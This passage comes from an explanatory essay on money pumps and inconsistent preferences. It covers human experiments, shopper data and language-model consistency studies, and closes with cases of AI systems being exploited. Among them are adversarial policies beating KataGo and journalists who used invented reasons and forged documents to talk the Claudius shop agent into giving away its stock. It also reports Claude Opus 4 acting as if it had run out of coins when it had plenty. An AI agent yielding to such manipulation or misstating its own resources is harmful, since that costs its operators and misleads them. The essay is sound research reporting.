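People might ask too much out of habit, as they would when selling a car, so most of the experiments use a procedure that makes bluffing pointless. The seller names a price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the seller gets the offer, and otherwise plays the bet. Someone who would accept $4 gains nothing by saying $5, because this can't raise the offer, and they miss a sale they wanted if the offer is $4.50.

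In a preference reversal, someone might price the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $3, yet choose the safer bet. The prices and the choice together look like a cycle, but people's choices alone seldom form one. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990, mostly with imaginary payoffs, by picking a sum between the two prices, such as $4, and asking people to choose between that sum and each bet. By Braga's account, only 10% of the reversals they could test this way involved a cycle of choices. In 84%, people chose the sum over the long shot, although they had priced the long shot higher.

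Most of these people therefore have fairly orderly preferences when they choose between options, but different preferences when they name a price. To pump them, a trader has to combine a choice with a price, because offering only choices, as in the three-way cycle of A, B and C, would make little money.

### Taking the volunteers' money

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran such a pump in 1985. As Braga describes it, each subject started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The subjects knew that the experimenter could make any trade with them consistent with their answers, but nobody told them about the pump.

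The experimenter then ran the money pump once on each pair of bets for which a subject had reversed their preference. If someone had chosen the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold them the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safer bet, and bought that back for $3. This left the subject $2 poorer and holding neither bet. These subjects then repeated the whole experiment. A comparison group also did it twice, without the pump.

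| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, pumped group | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, comparison group | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, pumped group | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average gap between the two prices, comparison group | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group and by 11% in the comparison group. The number of reversals multiplied by the average gap roughly measures how much an exploiter could take from each person. That amount fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the pumped group. It also fell in the comparison group, from about $9.10 to $5.70, so people improved somewhat with practice alone.

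The pumped group also started with more reversals, and both groups ended up with about the same number, so the effect on the number of reversals is less convincing. And because the experimenter could pump people in both runs, we can't tell whether they would have stayed consistent once the threat was gone.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a simpler and harsher procedure in 1990, with 83 people. Each person looked at one pair of bets, said which they preferred and named a fair price for each. If the answers conflicted, the person went through the money pump once for real money and then answered again about the same pair, repeating this until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people gave conflicting answers, and they needed an average of only 1.7 rounds to stop.

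Everyone then moved on to a second pair and a third. Braga gives the number of people who reversed on each, which we can split by whether they had already lost money on an earlier pair:

| | Already pumped | Not yet pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | – | 29 of 83 |
| Second pair | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third pair | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

The two groups had similar results on the second pair, at 17% and 20%. One would expect the people who had already been through the pump to do worse, because they were the ones who had shown themselves prone to reversals. By the third pair, they were doing much better than the others.

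It's less clear what they had learned. Nobody in this experiment got to play the bets, so, as Braga points out, it made no difference to the subjects which bets they liked. They could protect themselves by naming the same price for both. People evidently learn very fast to give answers that don't cost them money, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their preferences changed.

For that reason, the most interesting experiment also tested people on decisions where nobody could exploit them. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that after a market-like setting made people more consistent, they also became more consistent about purely hypothetical bets, even bets on experiences in nature such as seeing a grizzly bear. They had no money at stake in these questions, so avoiding exploitation can't easily explain the change, though the questions were the same kind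 they had trained on.

Participants became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. In a 2007 follow-up, summarized by Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren found that money pumps also led people to value unlikely prizes less outside this kind of experiment. At least some participants may have learned a rule of thumb, that long shots are worth less than they seem, rather than a general habit of checking their preferences. This rule helps with preference reversals but wouldn't with a cycle between, say, three job offers.

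### Learning without being exploited

In the same follow-up study, Cherry and Shogren found that merely explaining the pump with made-up examples had similar effects, even though people lost no money. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, removed the reversals without mentioning pumps, by letting people watch the lotteries being played before they made their decisions. These results fit Omohundro's idea that an agent might repair its own flaws once it can see them, although in both cases an experimenter showed people what they needed to see.

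High stakes may also reduce preference reversals. Braga describes an experiment by Peter Bohm in which finance students chose between a payment of about $200 in three months and a somewhat larger one in fifteen months, and put a value on each. When the payments were hypothetical, most of those who chose the earlier one put a higher value on the later one. When the students were bidding for real payments, only 15% did.

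Ordinary trading seems to teach less. Loomes and colleagues put their students in groups of five or seven and had them buy and sell the two bets in auctions. They repeated each auction six times, and after each round they told everyone the market price and whether they had traded. Nobody ran a pump. This is how many of the 175 students had preference reversals, counting both kinds:

| | First round | Sixth round |
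|---|---|---|
| Using prices they asked as sellers | 59 | 61 |
| Using prices they offered as buyers | 49 | 53 |

The same auctions did reduce a different inconsistency. People usually ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. For the long shot, this gap fell from an average of £1.46 in the first round to £0.53 in the sixth.

A likely reason is that an auction gives people feedback on only one of the two mistakes. Someone who asks too much for a bet fails to sell it at a price they would have been happy with, and can see this as soon as they learn the market price. But they can't learn from an auction result that their prices conflict with a choice they make elsewhere.

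Other work on markets is more encouraging. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that after five auctions the usual reversal had fallen from 75% to 28% of the cases where people chose the safer bet, but the opposite reversal had risen from 8% to 33% of the cases where they chose the long shot. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people were partly copying earlier market prices, which were low because the auction set them at the second-lowest asking price. *The Market*, by List and Millimet (2004), reports a field experiment with people aged 6 to 18 and concludes that market experience makes people more rational.

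Without an exploiter, inconsistency may cost too little for people to notice. Glenn Harrison calculated that in one of the early preference reversal experiments, being inconsistent cost people only about 12 cents in a decision that counted. Braga objects that the true cost could easily be four times as high, because an experimenter can't observe what a bet is worth to someone. But even 48 cents is small compared with the $3.27 that Berg and her colleagues took for the average reversal.

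### How much an exploiter could take from shoppers

Economists can also look for inconsistent preferences in what people buy. If a household buys one basket of food when it could have had another for less, it presumably prefers the one it bought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper buys coffee and pizza in two different months:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | $5 | $4 |
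| Price of pizza | $4 | $5 |
| What she buys | 7 coffees, 4 pizzas | 4 coffees, 7 pizzas |
| What she pays | $51 | $51 |
| Cost of the other month's basket | $48 | $48 |

In May a shopper buys the coffee basket although the pizza basket is $3 cheaper, and in June she buys the pizza basket although the coffee basket is $3 cheaper. If her tastes are the same in both months, she prefers each basket to the other.

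Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious such a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. The trader would buy the coffee basket at June prices and sell it to her at May prices, and buy the pizza basket at May prices and sell it to her at June prices. The profit is

p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x) = (51 − 48) + (51 − 48) = $6

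where p and x are the prices and the basket in May, p′ and x′ are those in June, and p · x is what basket x costs at prices p. The money pump index is this profit divided by what the shopper spent, here 6/102, or 5.9%. For a longer cycle of baskets, they add up the differences all the way around. The same method works on anything whose choices researchers can record at different prices, including a language model.

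Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the checkout records of 494 households shopping at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households, or 80%, made contradictory choices at least once. The typical index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent the average of $213. It was higher in older, poorer and less educated households.

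The 6% applies only to the months involved in a contradiction, and households averaged about three inconsistent pairs of months out of a possible 325. Counting two months per pair at $12.80 a month, that comes to about $77 over two years, or around 1.4% of the household's food spending. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that even a perfectly informed exploiter would have made very little.

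Some of these contradictions may not be real. The researchers knew the shelf price but often not the price the customer paid, mainly because of coupons. When they assumed errors about as large as the coupon discounts, they could not rule out that every household was consistent. Their test is biased toward not rejecting consistency, but it did not reject it in even 5% of cases until they assumed errors only a fifth as large. Changing tastes could also explain the contradictions, though these were no worse between summer and winter than between other seasons, even for ice cream.

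Passing the test is also weak evidence that a household has stable preferences. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets among products at random, only three or four out of 494 contradicted themselves.

The index is also hard to compute. With 26 periods, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of two, three or four baskets. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that calculating the average or median index over all cycles is computationally hard, which makes it impractical for large sets of supermarket data. This would be less of an obstacle for an exploiter, who needs only one profitable cycle. There are fast ways to check whether a household has any contradictions.

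*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the amount of money someone could pump from a consumer is a useful measure of how far the consumer is from maximizing utility. But nobody was exploiting the shoppers in these records, and Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character".

### Why no shop collects the money

To take the $6, a trader would have to know what the shopper buys at different prices, and the records don't show her contradiction until May is over. The trader would then need her to pay the May price for coffee she could buy elsewhere at the lower June price, which she has no reason to do. A supermarket with a loyalty card scheme may know exactly what she bought, but it can't make her trade at last month's prices.

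None of these obstacles exists in the laboratory. The subject has just told the experimenter their choice and their prices, and has agreed in advance to trade on those terms. The loss comes within minutes of the mistake, and in Chu and Chu's experiment it came repeatedly until the person changed their answers, so we would expect people to learn from it.

Loomes and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people usually meet such an obvious money pump only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with an offer, rather than by making their preferences consistent. A person with such a rule is still exploitable in Gustafsson's sense but hard to exploit in practice, and can go on pricing long shots too high for the rest of their life.

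People who reversed in Chu and Chu's experiment caught on after 1.7 rounds on average. At the invented costs used earlier for the exploitation threshold, pumping someone like that is profitable only if each round brings in more than about $12. Berg and her colleagues took about a quarter of that per reversal, but they were running an experiment and didn't need to make a profit.

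## Language models: how consistent their measured choices are

Researchers can test a language model for inconsistent preferences far more thoroughly than they can test a person. They can ask it thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation so that it can't match its answers to earlier ones. The model loses nothing in most of these tests, so they show how exploitable it is, not what AI agents have lost in practice. But they do test part of Omohundro's forecast, because if capable systems tend to become consistent, more capable models should contradict themselves less.

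### How to read a preference off a model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because many models favor whichever option comes first. The result for each pair is a percentage, such as choosing the parrot 76% of the time.

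They then looked for utilities that would produce these percentages. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, as if its value to the model varied a little from one answer to the next:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn a gap in utility into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and approaches 100% as the gap grows. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76%.

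The researchers leave some pairs out of the fit and check whether the utilities predict the model's choices on them. The predictions can be accurate only if the model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. As with the representation theorems, a good fit shows that the model chooses as if it had these utilities. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple statistical tool could estimate the utilities from activity inside the network, more accurately for larger models.

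### Does consistency rise with scale?

In this study, the better a model scored on a standard knowledge exam, the better the fitted utilities predicted its choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random. Larger models also valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as expected-utility maximization requires. When answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

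Cycles may become rarer partly because larger models are more decisive. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1. These averages give a consistent ranking, but asking about each pair once will produce a cycle about 10% of the time. If the gaps were three times as large, the ranking would be the same, but the cycle rate would fall to about 0.03%.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models the narrower task of choosing between investment portfolios. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and another had an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

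All twelve models favored a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their choices were also mostly transitive. When a model favored A over B and B over C, it favored A over C between 85.7% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

The models did much worse on a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom. Under this rule, adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two should not change how strongly a model favors one of those two over the other. The score is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which the third portfolio changes the odds between the other two, so a model whose odds don't change scores a perfect 1. The best model scored 0.920, a 17% change in the odds, and the worst scored 0.122, a change by a factor of about 15. Even a change that large may not reverse a model's preference. If the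 odds shifted against portfolio A by that factor, a model that had favored A over B by 100 to 1 would still favor it by more than 6 to 1, but one that had favored A by 4 to 1 would switch to B.

Four developers had a smaller and a larger model of about the same generation in the test:

| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
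| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku and 4.6 Sonnet | 0.857 → 1.000 | 0.498 → 0.503 |

In all four pairs, the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller one, but in three it did worse on the test of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster connect the low scores to the models' bias toward particular positions in the list. Decisiveness could also explain some of the pattern. If a model turns small differences in utility into long odds, anything that shifts those differences slightly will change the odds a lot. Among the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download), the scores fall as this sensitivity rises, with one exception. So the larger models' utilities may be no less stable than those of the smaller models.

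### Cycles that noise doesn't explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, examined the remaining inconsistencies more closely. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each.

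One model, gpt-oss-20b, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This cycle could be due to chance, so the researchers tested a more general rule. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Any model that chooses from a single ranking, with the same kind of random noise on every item, follows this rule. All seven models broke it by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

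A model can break this rule without having a cycle or a second ranking. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used allows the utilities of some outcomes to have a wider spread than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a spread of 3 while the others have 0.5. The model then picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 74%. That breaks the rule, which requires the model to pick A over C at least 92% of the time, even though the only ranking is A, B, C. But the formula can't produce a cycle like the one in gpt-oss-20b, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

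Chawla and colleagues suggest that such models behave as if they had several rankings and switched between them from answer to answer. Such a model's choices can form a cycle for the same reason as those of Bales's company board, with rankings in place of directors. If it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The researchers think the rankings could come from training on text by millions of people with conflicting values.

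Mixtures of rankings usually predicted answers on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. In the pedestrian comparisons, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five. But a mixture doesn't have to reflect different values, since DeepSeek-R1 14B also seemed to have several rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact. Two of them put Denver third and the main one put it 41st, when it is 19th.

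Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found evidence against the mixture account. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, with one question for each of the 21 pairs of seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model answered twelve versions of the 21 questions, and 36 of the resulting 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking. Answers chosen by coin toss would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets.

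Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A mixture allows a lot of variation, but within limits. For example, if a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time to fit a mixture.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve versions, the averages for four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders, so the pooling may have created some of the rankings they found. Wasson and colleagues also found that just reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

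Chawla and colleagues' results add some support for a link with scale. Gemma 4 31B broke their rule less than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B did better than Qwen 2.5 14B on the joke and city tasks, but worse on the pedestrian task.

### Preferences that predict choices but don't motivate

Gustafsson's pumps rely on the agent giving something up to get what it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested something close to this in language models.

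The researchers first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries and adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices between pairs not used in the fitting. The models then wrote competition entries for four kinds of task, including essays and translations. A sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which version was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

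| What the first version had that the second lacked | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked highly, instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is consistent with chance, while the effort appeal worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could tell, but a preferred outcome didn't lead the models to do it. This suggests that someone who learned a model's preferences from a questionnaire might find it unwilling to pay for them. However, the sponsor was imaginary, and nobody asked the models to pay money. Equal effort also may not mean indifference, since a good translator works equally hard for a client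 whose cause they like a little less.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found a similar gap in a setting where models could earn and spend coins. When rewards were available, Claude Opus 4 no longer reliably followed its stated preferences. It sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, even though it had plenty and had access to its balance.

### Probabilities that don't add up

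Tests of probability estimates have a clearer standard, since the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure a violation by how much money an arbitrageur could make from it.

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and, when asked separately, gives its opposite 60%. As in the earlier example of tickets on rain, a trader could make a sure profit, here 10 cents, on every pair of tickets the model would buy. To get a finite number, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the probability of something from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if it happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and a negative amount is a loss. Here the trader does best by moving the event from 50% to about 45% and its opposite from 60%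 to about 55%:

| | Trade on the event | Trade on its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −$0.106 | +$0.117 | +$0.01 |
| It doesn't happen | +$0.096 | −$0.086 | +$0.01 |

In general, for stated probabilities a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The researchers count only losses of $0.01 or more as failures, so that small random differences don't matter. A model whose answers were 50% and 51% would lose only $0.0001.

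By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks that compared its forecasts for an event and its opposite, and 56% of those that compared its forecasts for the same question worded differently. The questions came from forecasting websites. Models that were more consistent overall also tended to forecast more accurately. But when the researchers corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Exploiting only one kind of inconsistency might likewise leave the others in place.

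In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, 15 models estimated the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. The largest profit a trader could guarantee from these estimates varied by model, from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the profit tenfold.

In one example, the probabilities are 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. At prices matching these probabilities, a trader could buy 100 tickets on each of the first two for $78.33 in total and sell 100 on the third for $81.67, making $3.34 whatever happened. But Kalshi's standard fee on these trades would be $4.38, so the trader would lose about a dollar.

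### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some tests are stricter than others. Seven moral principles make 35 triples. A model that contradicted itself on just one triple would be 97% transitive by Buchanan and Foster's kind of measure, but Wasson and colleagues would count the whole set as a failure.

Consistency also depends on the subject of the choice. A portfolio has two numbers that a model can weigh against each other, but there is no obvious formula for comparing disloyalty with unfairness. Qwen 3.6 35B hardly broke Chawla and colleagues' rule at all on questions about city populations, but it was among the worst models on questions about which pedestrian to sacrifice.

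Averaging over wordings can hide large differences. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to accept or refuse offers on a user's behalf, such as a refund for waiting an extra hour. Llama 3.3 required about €0.96 when the question was in English and €6.14 when it was in French, and it refused even €1,000 when it was in Chinese.

Most of the preference tests also didn't let models reason before answering, often because the researchers needed the exact probability of the first token. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason first comply better with all four axioms taken together. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since o1-mini reasons, as do some of the models in which Chawla and colleagues found contradictions.

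There is little evidence yet on the strongest models of late 2026. Wasson and colleagues published in November, but they collected the models' answers between January and April. GPT-5.2 did best of their five models, with answers that fitted a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) tests for Dutch books by checking whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of one event, whether it ever rates a broader event less likely than a narrower one, and whether its probabilities add up correctly.

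Newer models may well be more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews this research and cites work in which training a model to forecast more accurately also reduced its arbitrage violations, even without direct training for consistency.

### What an exploiter could collect

Andrews also cites a 2025 study that built working money pumps and Dutch books against language models, so these inconsistencies are exploitable in principle. How much an exploiter could gain depends partly on the stakes. Buchanan and Foster find that a model's order of preference becomes unstable mainly when the model is almost indifferent between the options, and such a model won't pay much to swap. If it would pay 0.1% of a portfolio's value, it would pay $1 on a $1,000 portfolio, which is below the $1.77 threshold in the earlier example, but $1,000 on a $1 million portfolio. An inconsistency could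 therefore be expensive in a fund manager even if it is harmless in a shopping assistant.

A trader could also make money from noise in a model's choices alone. Suppose a model picks A over B 76% of the time, and a small fee doesn't change this. A trader who repeatedly offers to swap the item the model holds for the other one, each time in a fresh conversation, will collect two fees about every five and a half offers. If each offer costs the trader 10 cents, each completed swap costs about 27 cents, compared with 10 cents for a model that accepts every time. The model's operator could stop the pump by letting the model remember its earlier trades.

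Sensitivity to wording or to extra options doesn't lead directly to a sure loss, but a seller could still exploit it. For example, GPT-4o required about €5.32 for an hour's wait when the question described the user in the third person, and €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. A company that could choose the wording would save almost €3 per customer. A shop could also list a worse product next to the one it wants to sell, though this would change the model's choice only if that choice was already close.

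Some inconsistent choices cost the user money without giving an exploiter anything. Cedro and colleagues found that models sometimes turned down free money, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and often described the offer as suspicious when asked why. Refusing suspicious offers, much as people ignore strangers at the door, might also protect a model from some money pumps.

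## A Go program, a shop and marketplace agents: AI systems that were exploited

In most of those tests, nobody was trying to take anything from the models. Other AI systems have faced opponents who were, and have lost games, goods and money to them. An agent can lose to an opponent for several reasons, and only the last of these involves inconsistent preferences:

- Misjudgment: the agent gets the facts wrong, such as who is winning a game.
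- Gullibility: it goes along with what the other side tells it, without good reason.
- Weak bargaining: it gains from a deal, but less than it could have.
- A preference cycle: it finds every trade acceptable, even with the facts right, and ends up with less than it started with.

One way to tell a mistaken belief from circular preferences is to imagine giving the agent the facts. Someone who would sell a gold ring for $20 because they think it is brass will refuse once a jeweller tells them it is gold. Someone with circular preferences may keep paying for swaps, because they already know what they are getting.

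### A Go program that misread the board

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by completely surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program searches ahead for moves that make this chance high. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, the chance of winning is the expected utility, so KataGo is about as close to an expected-utility maximizer as working software gets.

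Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then added a rule against passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

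The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, enough for it to beat the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

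The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detects the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is a cycle in match results, not in KataGo's preferences. KataGo preferred winning to losing throughout but was wrong about which positions were winning. Making its probabilities consistent wouldn't have helped, since 99% for a win and 1% for a loss add up to 100% even when both are wrong.

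KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and amateurs have studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. The cost of the search may explain why. Training the second adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one graphics chip, or $53,000 at an assumed price of $1 an hour, and few people would pay that much to beat a free Go program.

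Once someone has found the trick, using it takes almost no effort. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people have since used it to beat several other strong Go programs. In the model of the exploiter, F was large and c was close to zero, so a single search made many programs easy to exploit.

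### Repairs that stopped only the known attack

To counter the trick, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the adversary won none of 50 games, even against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after about 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

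Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each:

| Defense | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, up to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
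| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

(The two rows for the nine rounds are for different adversaries.)

The adversary in the first row had found a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The others all used some version of the ring. Humans find these versions similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one separately.

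The defenses made KataGo harder to exploit. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Training the adversary for longer didn't raise that 4% win rate.

Tseng and colleagues used the different network to test one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its usual type of network determines whether a group of stones is safe from small areas of the board, which could fail for a large ring. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but could still be beaten with the ring.

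They now suspect that self-play left KataGo vulnerable. A program that only plays itself may not learn to defend against a trick that neither side uses. As Omohundro warned, competition removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting. KataGo had played a huge number of games against a superhuman opponent, but that opponent was KataGo itself, with the same weakness.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the weaknesses they exposed. A developer who sees a loss can usually prevent that particular one, but needs much more computing power to find the next weakness before an opponent does.

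### A shop that gave things away

In early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Almost all of the customers worked for Anthropic, and many enjoyed testing it.

Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

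Changing its mind like this was inconsistent, but the customers profited from the discounts rather than from the inconsistency, and would have gained more if Claudius had never tried to stop. A shopkeeper who always preferred a happy customer to $5 could have coherent preferences and go bankrupt sooner. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. If so, the problem was that Claudius had different goals from those a shop's owner would want it to have, which the axioms allow.

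The metal cubes came closer to a money pump. Claudius bought many of them and then priced them below what it had paid. If it paid $100 for a cube and sold it for $80, it would seem to prefer the cube to $100, $80 to the cube, and presumably $100 to $80. Those preferences form a cycle, and anyone who could sell cubes to the shop and buy them back could repeat the trades. Employees later tried something similar by asking to buy gold bars, which they could have resold, for less than the market price.

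But Claudius had quoted prices without checking its costs. A shopkeeper who thinks a cube cost $60 has a good reason to sell it for $80, so this looks more like misjudgment than a real preference cycle. Claudius also missed profits that nobody else collected. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

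Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company switched the shop to newer models and changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. The company also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the most effective changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

Anthropic had less success when it added a second AI agent as a manager to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it had many of the same blind spots.

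The employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer people trying to exploit the shop, rather than from the shop becoming harder to exploit.

Anthropic then lent the system to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose technology columnist, Joanna Stern, discussed the results in WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). The journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Some invented business reasons for their requests or showed it forged documents. An agent with coherent preferences would also have handed over the goods if it had believed the journalists.

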